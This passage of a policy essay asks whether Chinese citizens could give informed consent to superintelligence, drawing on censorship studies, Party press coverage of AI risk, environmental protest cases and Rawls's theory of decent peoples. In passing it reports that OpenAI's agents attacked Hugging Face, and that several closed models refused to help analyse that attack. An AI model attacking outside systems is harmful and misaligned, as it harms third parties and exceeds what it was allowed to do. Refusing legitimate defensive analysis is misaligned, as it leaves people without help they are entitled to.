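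A six-month pause is far milder than a ban with no end date, and GPT-4 was nowhere near superintelligence. The same Beijing organisation also surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a Chinese term that covers everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. About three-quarters thought it could be achieved, but most did not expect it before 2050. Among Corvino and Li's students, only half believed AI would ever become more intelligent than humans, and 17% worried it could threaten the human race. People who think superintelligence is decades away, or impossible, have little reason to form a view on whether to ban it. These surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and AI's progress since then may have changed many minds.

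## Can consent be informed where the state controls the media?

In China the government controls most of the ways people can learn about superintelligence. It supervises every newspaper and broadcaster, makes internet companies delete forbidden posts, and blocks many foreign websites with the Great Firewall, a national system of filters. Chinese readers can still find plenty of articles warning that AI might destroy humanity. Whether their consent could be informed depends on what the censors remove.

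### What the censors remove

The best-known research is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could act, and later found that about 13% had disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of the government, including attacks on corrupt officials and the one-child policy. They usually deleted posts about events that might bring crowds together, largely regardless of whether the writer supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from radiation. Censors deleted posts about the rush to buy salt, although the rumour had nothing to do with politics.

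The deleted posts might have differed from the others in some way the researchers had missed, so they followed up with an experiment, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, some supporting the government and some criticising it. The censors again concentrated on posts about protests, whichever side the writer took. The researchers also set up their own social media site in China and asked their software supplier how to censor it. They learned that the government leaves much of the censorship to the companies that run websites, which can choose from a wide range of tools.

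These findings are more than ten years old, and Xi's government has since tightened its control of the internet. The first study may also have overstated the censors' tolerance. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky reanalysed its data in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) and argued that much of the uncensored criticism was about policies the government had asked for comments on.

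On this evidence, a Chinese blogger could write that superintelligence might kill everyone, and perhaps complain that a ministry was regulating AI badly, but could not ask readers to gather outside DeepSeek's offices. That restriction limits what people know as well as what they can do, because a large protest shows people that others share their private doubts.

Censors can also change their minds about a subject. In February 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about China's air pollution. It drew more than 150 million views within days. The environment minister praised it, but about a week later it disappeared from Chinese video sites. Censors had tolerated complaints about smog for years, but they probably objected to one reaching so many people.

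### Friction and flooding

Most people in China never get into trouble for what they read. Roberts argued in *Censored* (2018) that the government relies less on fear than on friction and flooding. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. A search engine might leave out a result, or a reader might have to pay for a virtual private network (VPN) to get round the Great Firewall. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, most of which praise China or change the subject instead of arguing with critics.

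A determined reader can get around both methods, but most people are not very determined. Yuyu Chen and David Yang showed this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of them never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

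Chen and Yang then paid some students for correct answers to quizzes based on foreign news reports. Many of these students went on reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about events the government censors, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but too little for it to spread widely while so few students were looking for it.

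If the buy-in condition required China to lift censorship of AI before measuring public support, a few weeks of openness would therefore achieve little. People would need a reason to look for uncensored information and time to get into the habit. Chen and Yang's experiment also suggests that many opinions in the surveys might change if people did look, though it studied political news, not attitudes to technology.

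Friction works best when people don't notice it. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, William Hobbs and Roberts found that many mainland users got VPNs to reach it again and then went on to other blocked sites, such as Facebook and Twitter. Abruptly banning discussion of AI risk after years of allowing it might likewise make some people more curious.

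### American warnings in Chinese

For now, the government allows a good deal of that discussion. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources. They covered four Western essays that expect superintelligence within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for the United States to stay ahead through a vast government project.
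- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states could deter each other from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks and possible defences.

Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they described, and many summarised it seriously and accurately. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay probably each had over a million readers in total. That is a lot for a long argument about AI, but only about one in a thousand of China's internet users.

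The same sources were much less open about China. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, which is largely about that competition, and 18% for Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". The financial news provider Wall Street News translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

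AI Frontiers attributes most of these changes to self-censorship. The original essays are freely available in China, and some sources discussed China directly, so there was probably no official order to remove the subject. Editors may also have thought their readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

This is plausible, but it does not make the omissions independent of the state. Website operators decide for themselves what to delete because the government punishes them if they delete too little. The researcher could also only use articles that were still online. King, Pan and Roberts collected posts before the censors reached them, but a search months later would miss anything the censors had removed. The share of articles that originally mentioned China could therefore have been higher than 43%.

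Chinese coverage of AI's dangers became more dramatic in September 2026, after several researchers at American companies issued public warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translated report from the Party-run newspaper Global Times, which said three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The business site Huxiu published *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an essay about a future in which humans lose control of their own fate. Its author quoted one Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, and pointed out that Silicon Valley has an interest in presenting itself as the only safe guardian of a dangerous technology.

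### The official line in 2026

The Party's publications are a better guide to what the government will tolerate. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), in which a commentator asked Zeng Yi why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng, who had signed the October 2025 statement, was unusually direct. In excerpts that China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that even a small difference between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He doubted that the usual method of training AI on human feedback would prevent this, and concluded that it would be "better to slow down a bit".

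China Daily's editors added that these were not necessarily the newspaper's views. They described the open letter as a call for a temporary "prohibition" but left out its demand for public support. Zeng also did not say in these excerpts that the public should decide. He wanted an international institution to coordinate AI governance.

Other writers in the Party press did not take up the call to slow down. In June the journal Red Flag Manuscript published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026), on what people need as AI gets stronger. Yang blamed panic about machines replacing humans on ignorance of the technology, and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic mistakes. In July Xi Jinping said AI should be like a fine horse that runs fast and steadily. An editorial on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained that stability without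 speed is stagnation, while speed without stability is reckless.

*让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (Chen and Li, 2026), an August People's Daily article on the same speech, says speed matters because AI increasingly rewards whoever gets ahead, so a country that is one step slower may lose the initiative. American opponents of a slowdown say much the same about falling behind China.

An American accident made it easier for the Party press to write about losing control of AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026). Zhong wrote that many experts consider the risk real and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. He also explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. He blamed the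 American government for putting the market before safety, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

In the People's Daily, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026) used the same incident to recommend Chinese technology. Several closed AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face's engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Both articles are fairly informative about what OpenAI's agents did, but neither mentions a dangerous failure by a Chinese model.

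The government was less receptive when American researchers and executives called for a slowdown in September. The Straits Times reported that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". In his essay that month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Much of his concern was about hostile people using AI against the Party, which he warned could endanger "political, institutional and ideological security" (Business Standard, 2026, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*).

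Chen listed influence operations among the dangers, which could be awkward for anyone who wanted to campaign against superintelligence in China. The Chinese police might well treat a campaign as an influence operation if it drew on American essays and asked China to stop.

The strongest official warning came in mid-November, in the journal Qiushi. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people had not expected, and that humanity might not survive. In Matt Sheehan's view, no Chinese publication with this much authority had used stronger language about existential risk. Some Chinese readers took "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy.

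Within ten months, the Party press had published a scientist who wanted to slow down, an article that treated fear of AI as confusion, and a warning about human survival. That is a wider range of opinion than many Americans would expect. The Party also decided when each one appeared. A writer can discuss extinction more safely after Qiushi has done so, but the risk rises again if the leadership later decides that such talk is harming an important national project.

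The public has almost no part in any of this. On 1 December the People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang, 2026), an article by the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences about keeping AI safe and controllable. Zhang listed four kinds of responsibility: government regulation, company duties, industry self-discipline and "social supervision". He then gave specific tasks to the government, companies and industry bodies, but none to the public. One of the industry bodies' tasks was to help society form a consensus on safe development.

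### What a chatbot can tell them

Chinese people can also ask an AI system about AI, but every chatbot legally available to the public in China has to meet standards set by the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism and propaganda, the standards that came into force in November 2025 require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least once a month. The standards cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The Chinese term for AI safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an official who promises safe AI may partly mean AI that gives politically acceptable answers.

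The China Media Project gave three Chinese models a harmless request to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and said the government was working hard to protect the traditions of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government's efforts. The project did not ask about superintelligence. A chatbot that passed the official tests could probably explain the paperclip example quite well, but would be much less useful to someone who asked whether the Party could be trusted with a superintelligence.

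### Is this enough for informed consent?

Medicine has the most developed rules on informed consent. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court held that doctors must tell patients about the alternatives to a treatment and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. By the same standard, Chinese citizens deciding about superintelligence would want to know whether it might kill them, who would control it, and whether accidents had already happened in Chinese laboratories. They would also want to hear from people who thought China should not build it at all.

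Chinese readers can learn from Huxiu, and now from Qiushi, that superintelligence might kill them, but they will find much less about who would control it. Wall Street News cut the part of Amodei's essay that presented AI in the hands of the Chinese government as a path to totalitarian rule. That passage could be wrong, but the people who would have to live under such a government have more reason than anyone to read it.

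Accidents in China would be even harder to learn about. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness. Local police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. State investigators later found that the police had acted improperly, but by then Li had died of Covid-19. A researcher at a Chinese AI company who noticed a model behaving dangerously would have to consider the same risk. Even if the government wanted to know about the problem, a manager or a city official could still punish them for mentioning it.

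Some people would reply that democratic publics are badly informed too. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained that most voters have little reason to study the issues because one vote almost never decides an election. The students in Chen and Yang's study behaved similarly when they ignored foreign news they could read for free. Many Americans wrongly believe that China leads in AI, and few have read *AI 2027*. If consent required most people to understand the subject, no country would satisfy the buy-in condition.

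A more reasonable standard is whether critics are free to tell people what they are missing. Critics in the United States have that freedom. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", The New York Times reported the accusation, and any politician or campaign group could repeat it. The standard is modest, since American companies keep many things secret and most voters will never hear of Coxon, yet China does not meet it. Global Times could tell Chinese readers what Anthropic's researchers feared, but a researcher who said the same about DeepSeek could not count on any Chinese newspaper to print it.

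Censorship can leave the government itself badly informed about the risks, even if a competent government might otherwise explain them better than American social media does. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that during China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, local officials competed to report good harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. At the height of the famine, Chinese leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. A laboratory that wanted to keep its funding would have a similar reason to report that its AI was under control.

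## Have protests in China worked as a public veto on technology?

People who know little about a technology can still refuse to live next to it. Since 2007, protesters in Chinese cities have forced officials to abandon chemical plants, a copper smelter and nuclear facilities, although the protesters had no legal right to block them. If this de facto public veto extended to superintelligence, the asymmetry objection's premise that the Chinese public cannot enforce a refusal would be false.

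Protest is common in China. Tang (2020) reports in *Why do large-scale land protests in China succeed or fail?* that official counts of "mass incidents" rose from 8,700 in 1993 to 87,000 in 2005, after which the government stopped publishing them. Most were small, and Steinhardt and Wu's *In the Name of the Public* puts the average at 51 people in 2003. It describes the typical protesters of that period as neighbours or workmates seeking redress for something that had already happened to them. Protests against new industrial projects have often been much larger, and people usually joined them to prevent harm.

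### What became of the projects

A 2007 protest in Xiamen, a port in south-eastern China, became the model for later campaigns. A company planned to build a plant there to make paraxylene (PX), a chemical used in polyester and plastic bottles. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) approved the plant in 2006, although the national environmental agency wanted changes that would have meant moving it. In March 2007 a professor at Xiamen University persuaded 105 fellow members of a national advisory body to back a motion against the site. Newspapers took up the story, and anonymous messages urged people to protest, partly by falsely claiming that international organisations wanted such plants at least 100 kilometres from homes. On 1 and 2 June thousands of people took a "collective stroll" through the city centre. The environmental agency then carried out a new assessment, officials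 held a public hearing, and by December they had shelved the plant.

The company then moved the project to Zhangzhou, a poorer city nearby. According to Dialogue Earth's *How are ‘nimby’ campaigns changing China?*, work began there before regulators had approved the revised environmental assessment, and the environment ministry imposed a 200,000 yuan fine. In 2015 the plant exploded, as the campaigners in Xiamen had feared.

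Other projects ended differently. The crowd sizes below are rough, because reporters in China often can't publish accurate numbers. For Xiamen, press estimates range from 8,000 to 30,000, and a survey that Steinhardt and Wu cite implies about 150,000.

| Project | Protest | Crowd | First official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PX plant, Xiamen | June 2007 | 8,000 or more | New assessment and public hearing | Moved to Zhangzhou |
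| PX plant, Dalian | August 2011 | About 12,000 | Promise to close and move it | Quietly resumed |
| Copper smelter, Shifang | July 2012 | Thousands | Tear gas, then a promise not to build | Cancelled |
| PX plant, Ningbo | October 2012 | About 1,000 at the largest protest | Clashes, then a promise not to build | Cancelled |
| Uranium fuel plant, Jiangmen | July 2013 | About 1,000 | Withdrawal of the plan within a day or so | Cancelled |
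| PX plant, Maoming | March 2014 | Over 1,000 | Police violence, then a promise to respect majority opinion | Delayed |
| Nuclear reprocessing plant, Lianyungang | August 2016 | Thousands | Suspension of work on choosing a site | Delayed |

In Dalian, a storm had broken the sea wall beside a PX plant that was already running. Officials promised to relocate the plant, but by December 2012 it was operating again on the same site. Comedians in the region joked repeatedly about "hoodwinking", according to Dialogue Earth's *Local officials in China in muddle over protests*.

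Even cancelling a project seldom affected the technology much. China still became the world's largest producer of PX. After Lianyungang refused the reprocessing plant, the state nuclear company kept building a smaller one in the Gansu desert, where few people live close enough to object.

Waste incinerators have been another frequent target. Officials moved planned incinerators in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Guangzhou after protests of 100 to about 1,000 people. In Panyu, the district where the Guangzhou incinerator was planned, the campaigners later founded an environmental group, and the city adopted its recommendations on sorting waste.

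In May 2014, thousands of people in Hangzhou clashed with police over a planned incinerator. Officials promised not to start building without residents' support, took several thousand residents to see modern incinerators in other cities, and opened the plant in 2017. This looks a lot like the buy-in condition being applied, except that the officials who wanted the plant also decided when residents had been persuaded.

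### Why some protests succeeded

In *Collective Resistance in China* (2010), the political scientist Yongshun Cai described four ways local governments respond to protests: ignoring the protesters, repressing them, meeting all their demands, or meeting some demands while punishing some protesters. Concessions cost money and may encourage others to protest. But repression that goes badly can lead the central government to intervene, which is a risk for local officials because their jobs depend on their superiors.

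Beijing's attitude mattered more than the size of the crowd when Li, Koppenjan and Verweij (2016), in *Governing Environmental Conflicts in China*, compared ten disputes over PX plants and incinerators between 2007 and 2013. They used news reports, documents and 32 interviews, and reduced each dispute to yes-or-no answers to four questions:

- Did more than 5,000 people join the largest protest?
- Did the protest cause injuries or deaths?
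- Was the project still at an early stage?
- Did ministries or the national media support the project after the protest?

They then looked for combinations of answers that always went with a concession. Local governments had cancelled or moved seven of the ten projects. Beijing supported none of those seven and all three of the others. Officials in Nanjing moved an incinerator after about 100 people complained, while 12,000 marchers in Dalian failed.

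Three projects picked at random would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the three failures, so the pattern is probably not luck. A bigger worry is that the researchers judged Beijing's position after the protests, when ministries may already have known which projects would survive. They also acknowledge that local officials can read silence as approval.

Among the ten cases, all three projects that the central government supported were well advanced or already operating, so the comparison can't show what happens when people object early to something the central government wants. An early campaign against superintelligence might well be in that position.

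Steinhardt and Wu used interviews and documents to look more closely at four campaigns. Three were against the plants in Xiamen and Panyu and a PX plant in Kunming, and the fourth was to save old trees in Nanjing from a new subway line. In these campaigns, strangers acted together on behalf of a whole city before construction had gone too far, while journalists, academics and environmental groups put the case to officials. Steinhardt and Wu doubt that either the crowds or this support from prominent people would have been enough alone to make Xiamen give way. But they chose well-known campaigns that had mostly worked, so their study can't show how often the same methods fail.

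It can also be hard to say whether a protest worked. Steinhardt and Wu count the Kunming protest as a success because the environment ministry put the plant on hold, but Li and colleagues count it as a failure because planning later resumed.

Tang compared five land protests between 2012 and 2017 and also found that early protests and those with sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press did better. Violent protests were also more successful in Tang's cases, though Li and colleagues classed five of the seven successful protests they studied as non-violent.

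Officials have learned to check in advance whether a project might cause unrest. In 2013 the National Development and Reform Commission was preparing to use a "social stability risk assessment" for large investments that needed central approval. Fear of protest can therefore change a project even if nobody protests.

### Inland reactors and genetically modified rice

Public opposition has also helped to slow two technologies nationwide, one of which is nuclear power. When the Fukushima disaster struck Japan in March 2011, Chinese companies were preparing to build nuclear power stations at three inland sites, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. The government froze all new approvals, and in 2012 it resumed them only for the coast.

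Retired officials in Wangjiang, an Anhui county across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site, had petitioned against the plant, and the county government took up their case. Wangjiang would have shared the danger while Jiangxi collected most of the tax revenue. Public opinion was one reason for the halt, but the leadership also worried about droughts and about contaminating a river that supplies hundreds of millions of people. At the beginning of 2026, China had still not started building any of the three stations. But it approved 41 reactors on the coast between 2022 and April 2025, so the halt mainly affected where China built reactors.

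Genetically modified (GM) rice has faced a longer delay. The agriculture ministry certified two strains as safe in 2009 but never let farmers grow them commercially. Steinhardt and Wu describe the movement against GM food as a coalition of Greenpeace, celebrities and nationalist Maoists. In a national survey that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, 47% of respondents viewed GM food negatively and 12% viewed it positively. About 14% believed it was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

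The government deferred to this opinion until it wanted the technology badly enough to override it. In December 2023, worried about relying on imported animal feed, it licensed companies to produce GM maize and soybean seed, and farmers now grow both. GM rice, which people would eat directly, was still not on the market at the start of 2026.

Opponents of GM crops in China held up planting for fourteen years, but Chinese scientists kept developing the crops throughout. Xi Jinping told officials in 2013 to be bold in research and cautious about commercial use. Superintelligence would look very different after a fourteen-year delay, but the research could itself cause a disaster, so a public that could delay only the products would have little protection.

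### The end of zero-COVID

China's retreat from its zero-COVID policy is the most disputed case. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, often holding blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

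The protests probably brought forward a change that was already coming, though nobody outside the leadership knows by how much. The timing suggests that they had an effect, but the government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November. It was also under other pressures, as the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it and mass testing had drained local budgets. Police later detained some of the protesters.

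Whatever its exact effect, the movement broke the usual pattern because people in many cities protested against a national policy that Xi had personally defended. Lockdowns had given them the same grievance at the same time, often by confining them to their homes, so they needed little organisation. But they had no way to make the government prepare for the end of the restrictions. It lifted them in winter, when many old people had not had enough vaccine doses, and Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the following two months.

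### Protest under Xi Jinping

Many of the successful campaigns took place before Xi came to power in late 2012 or in the few years after. Steinhardt and Wu explain that joining a protest became less risky during the 2000s, while commercial newspapers and environmental groups multiplied. Xi's government then arrested activists, lawyers and journalists, and put more pressure on universities. The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022) also lists new security laws, block-by-block policing, and a system for controlling people the authorities consider likely to protest.

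Petitioning, the official way to take a complaint to higher authorities, has become harder too. AsiaNews (2026) reports that an official in Shaanxi province admitted that the people sent to monitor and block petitioners now outnumber the petitioners.

Even counting protests in China can lead to arrest. Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu recorded 74,452 protests between June 2013 and their arrest in June 2016, and Lu received a four-year prison sentence. In September 2026 the citizen journalist Feng Rui disappeared. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) cites reports that police in Guangzhou had detained him over a review of the previous year's labour disputes.

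People in China are still protesting. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), by the American non-profit Freedom House, recorded 846 acts of dissent between April and June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. 吳's *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (2026) gives the monitor's figure for July to September as 948, a fall of 33%. Much of the decline may reflect censorship rather than fewer protests. Freedom House estimates that a new censorship campaign, begun in February, halved the number of posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In an earlier sample of 2,970 such posts, it found that two-thirds had disappeared.

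Workers, homeowners and rural residents led 80% of the protests between July and September. Many of these protests were over unpaid wages, housing or land, similar to the narrow grievances that were typical before Xiamen. The newer sort of campaign relied on journalists and environmental groups to speak for a whole city, and they are the people Xi's government has done most to silence.

### Protests over AI

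AI had not become a visible cause of street protest in China by late 2026. Neither Freedom House's highlights for the second quarter nor 吳's account of the third mentions it, though censorship could be hiding small protests.

AI has given some people in China reason to complain. In Wuhan, robotaxis put taxi drivers out of work, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026). The drivers got their jobs back mainly because of a malfunction rather than protest. Some of the cars stalled and blocked traffic, and the fleet came off the roads for an investigation. Courts have also awarded compensation to office workers whose employers replaced them with AI, according to the same report.

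The official trade union newspaper, Workers' Daily, has urged regulators to protect workers and warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). The courts and the official union give people some hope of getting help without protesting. They also turn objections to AI into claims for money, which a company can pay while it continues to develop the technology.

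Data centres have caused few visible disputes in China, although they now provoke opposition in much of the United States. In rural Guizhou, where Huawei has its largest data centre, residents told AFP that the industry had brought better roads and jobs (The Star, *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, 2026). They may have meant it, but people in China have to be careful about criticising central government policy to foreign reporters. Wages in Guizhou grew more slowly over the past decade than in almost every other province.

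In Johor, Malaysia, more than 50 residents protested at the construction site of a Chinese company's data centre over dust and their water supply, according to the South China Morning Post. Residents in China could have the same complaints, but they would take a greater risk by making them in public.

### Could people stop superintelligence in the same way?

In most of the successful protests in China, people opposed a site near their homes and feared a harm they could picture. It also helped if officials disagreed, and if protesters could blame a local government without challenging Beijing.

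A developer could train a superintelligence wherever there are enough chips and electricity, and China already puts many of its data centres in the thinly populated west. Moving the PX plant at least protected the people of Xiamen, but moving a training run from Guizhou to Inner Mongolia would protect nobody, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would be just as dangerous to Guizhou wherever it was trained.

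The harm from superintelligence is also hard to see in advance. Lost jobs are easier to picture than human extinction, and a death could set off protests quickly. Freedom House has found at least 28 cases since 2024 in which one person's suffering or death led hundreds to protest. But if a robotaxi killed a child, protesters would probably want the cars off the road, and a city could agree to that without affecting any AI laboratory's research.

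Chinese agencies have different priorities on AI, and a split between agencies helped the protesters in Xiamen. But the central leadership supports AI as a whole, and in the ten disputes that Li and colleagues studied, no protest stopped a project that Beijing supported. Superintelligence might be an exception if Matt Sheehan is right that Xi mainly wants AI for industry. The leadership could then give up superintelligence and keep the industrial uses it values.

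A campaign against superintelligence would still have to address Beijing directly, because no mayor could stop a national AI programme. The people of Xiamen could ask the central government to overrule their mayor. The zero-COVID protesters also challenged national policy, but they had the advantage that almost everyone in China had lived under it.

Protesters also need to hear about a project in time. People in Wuxi learned about an incinerator only in 2011, when its trial operation began. About 10,000 of them protested, and the city abandoned the plant only after a violent confrontation involving some 4,000 riot police. A Chinese laboratory might not announce that it was training a superintelligence, and if the system was dangerous, a protest that started during its trial operation could come too late.

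## Can consultation without elections make a decision legitimate?

Protesters in China sometimes make officials concede, but they have no right to an answer. The government says it also listens through public comment on draft laws and through people's congresses at every level, from township to national. If these channels are good enough, China's leaders could claim public support for superintelligence without holding a free election.

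That claim would need an account of legitimacy. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan, 2002) calls a government legitimate if it is morally justified in making and enforcing laws, whether or not people believe it is. The best-known argument that consultation can give a government without free elections good moral standing comes from John Rawls, a philosopher who spent most of his career defending liberal democracy.

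### What makes a people decent

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asked how liberal democracies should treat other kinds of society. He described five kinds:

- Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies.
- Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and give their members a substantial role in political decisions.
- Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their members no meaningful role.
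- Outlaw states wage war for their own advantage or violate human rights.
- Burdened societies are too poor, or too damaged by their history, to govern themselves well.

Rawls thought liberal peoples should accept decent peoples as equals, not merely leave them alone. In his view, liberal governments should not even offer them subsidies to become more liberal.

Rawls's list of human rights includes life, subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. He counted articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper. That leaves out articles 19 to 21, which cover free expression, free association and elections, so a people can be decent without those rights. But its laws must create real moral duties, so that people have better reasons than fear to obey them, and its judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe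 that the law serves a common good. They show this by defending the law in public.

A decent people also needs some way for its members to take part in decisions. Rawls described one, the decent consultation hierarchy, in which the government hears people as members of groups, such as religious communities and occupations, rather than as individual voters. Members may dissent, and the government must take their dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials can't refuse to listen because they consider the critics incompetent. Critics who find the reply unconvincing may protest again if they explain why, and should get a fuller answer.

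As an example Rawls imagined Kazanistan, a Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but where other religions flourish and their members can become military commanders. Its consultation follows six guidelines:

1. The government consults every group.
2. Every person belongs to a group.
3. Each group's representatives include some of its own members, who share its fundamental interests.
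4. The rulers weigh what each group says, and officials explain the decision if asked.
5. The decision follows the country's declared priorities.
6. Those priorities fit into a scheme of cooperation whose terms are fair and explicit.

In Kazanistan, a country Rawls imagined, dissent has led to important reforms in the rights of women. Rawls admitted that Kazanistan is not perfectly just, but thought something like it was the best we can "realistically—and coherently—hope for".

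Rawls also observed, in a footnote on Islamic political institutions, that rulers have often consulted their subjects to obtain a promise of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition is. A government could hold many meetings for those purposes without meeting his standard.

### Critics and defenders

Rawls argued by analogy that because a liberal state tolerates citizens with nonliberal religions or philosophies, liberal peoples should tolerate nonliberal societies. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, replied that the analogy fails because liberal toleration covers doctrines, not rival political systems. A liberal state can let a church choose its leaders without a vote, but it would not let the church govern the country that way. Pogge (2001) similarly asked why people who reject liberalism should get an accommodation abroad that they don't get at home.

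Several critics objected to treating a whole people as one person. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, pointed out that Rawls's theory gives societies interests of their own and holds them responsible for their choices over time. Citizens of a hierarchical society may have had no part in those choices. Tan, following Beitz, compared such citizens to children who suffer for their parents' mistakes. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, objected that Rawls's theory of a single society counts only the interests of individuals, while his international theory gives those interests no weight. He thought people at the bottom of a hierarchy should not bear the full consequences of national decisions they were excluded from making. He was writing about economic costs, but the point applies more strongly to a technology that might kill them.

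Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argued that the populations of real states are often not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that the theory has no principles for conflicts between groups inside a state. This is a serious difficulty in applying the theory to China, where Tibetans and Uyghurs may not share Beijing's idea of the common good.

Rawls's defenders usually answer that he was not trying to show that hierarchical societies are just. In a chapter also called *The Law of Peoples* (2007), Samuel Freeman explains that Rawls still believed every society should become a just democracy. Rawls was asking what foreign policy a liberal people should have while many societies are not liberal. He argued that respect would encourage decent peoples to reform, while contempt would cause resentment. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* similarly argues that gradual change might produce more democracy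 in the long term. Another defence, *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, distinguishes using state power to limit differences from using it to oppress people, and argues that critics have confused the two.

Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, gives the most useful defence here. On this view, a decent people deserves respect because its members govern themselves together, even if unequally. If such a society goes wrong, the mistake is "theirs to make". But this holds only if dissenters, minorities and the worst-off have a voice and the people in power respond to it. Macedo quotes the human rights scholar Jack Donnelly on leaders who appeal to "Asian values". Donnelly argued that if Asian cultures differ as these leaders say, Asians could be trusted to use ordinary human rights in ways that suit their culture.

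Macedo's argument is persuasive, but it makes decency hard to achieve. A government can't claim the respect due to self-government just by saying its people prefer to be ruled this way. In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) thought even Kazanistan was too little to hope for, and Pogge wondered whether the world has to accommodate decent societies if none exist.

Buchanan took a stricter position on legitimacy, arguing that where a country has the institutions needed to authorise its rulers democratically, only a democratic government is legitimate. A country recovering from civil war might lack those institutions. China has a working state, a census, and long experience of organising votes for local congresses, so its main obstacle to free elections is that the Party forbids them. By Buchanan's standard, no amount of consultation would make China's government legitimate.

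### Can merit or good results take the place of consent?

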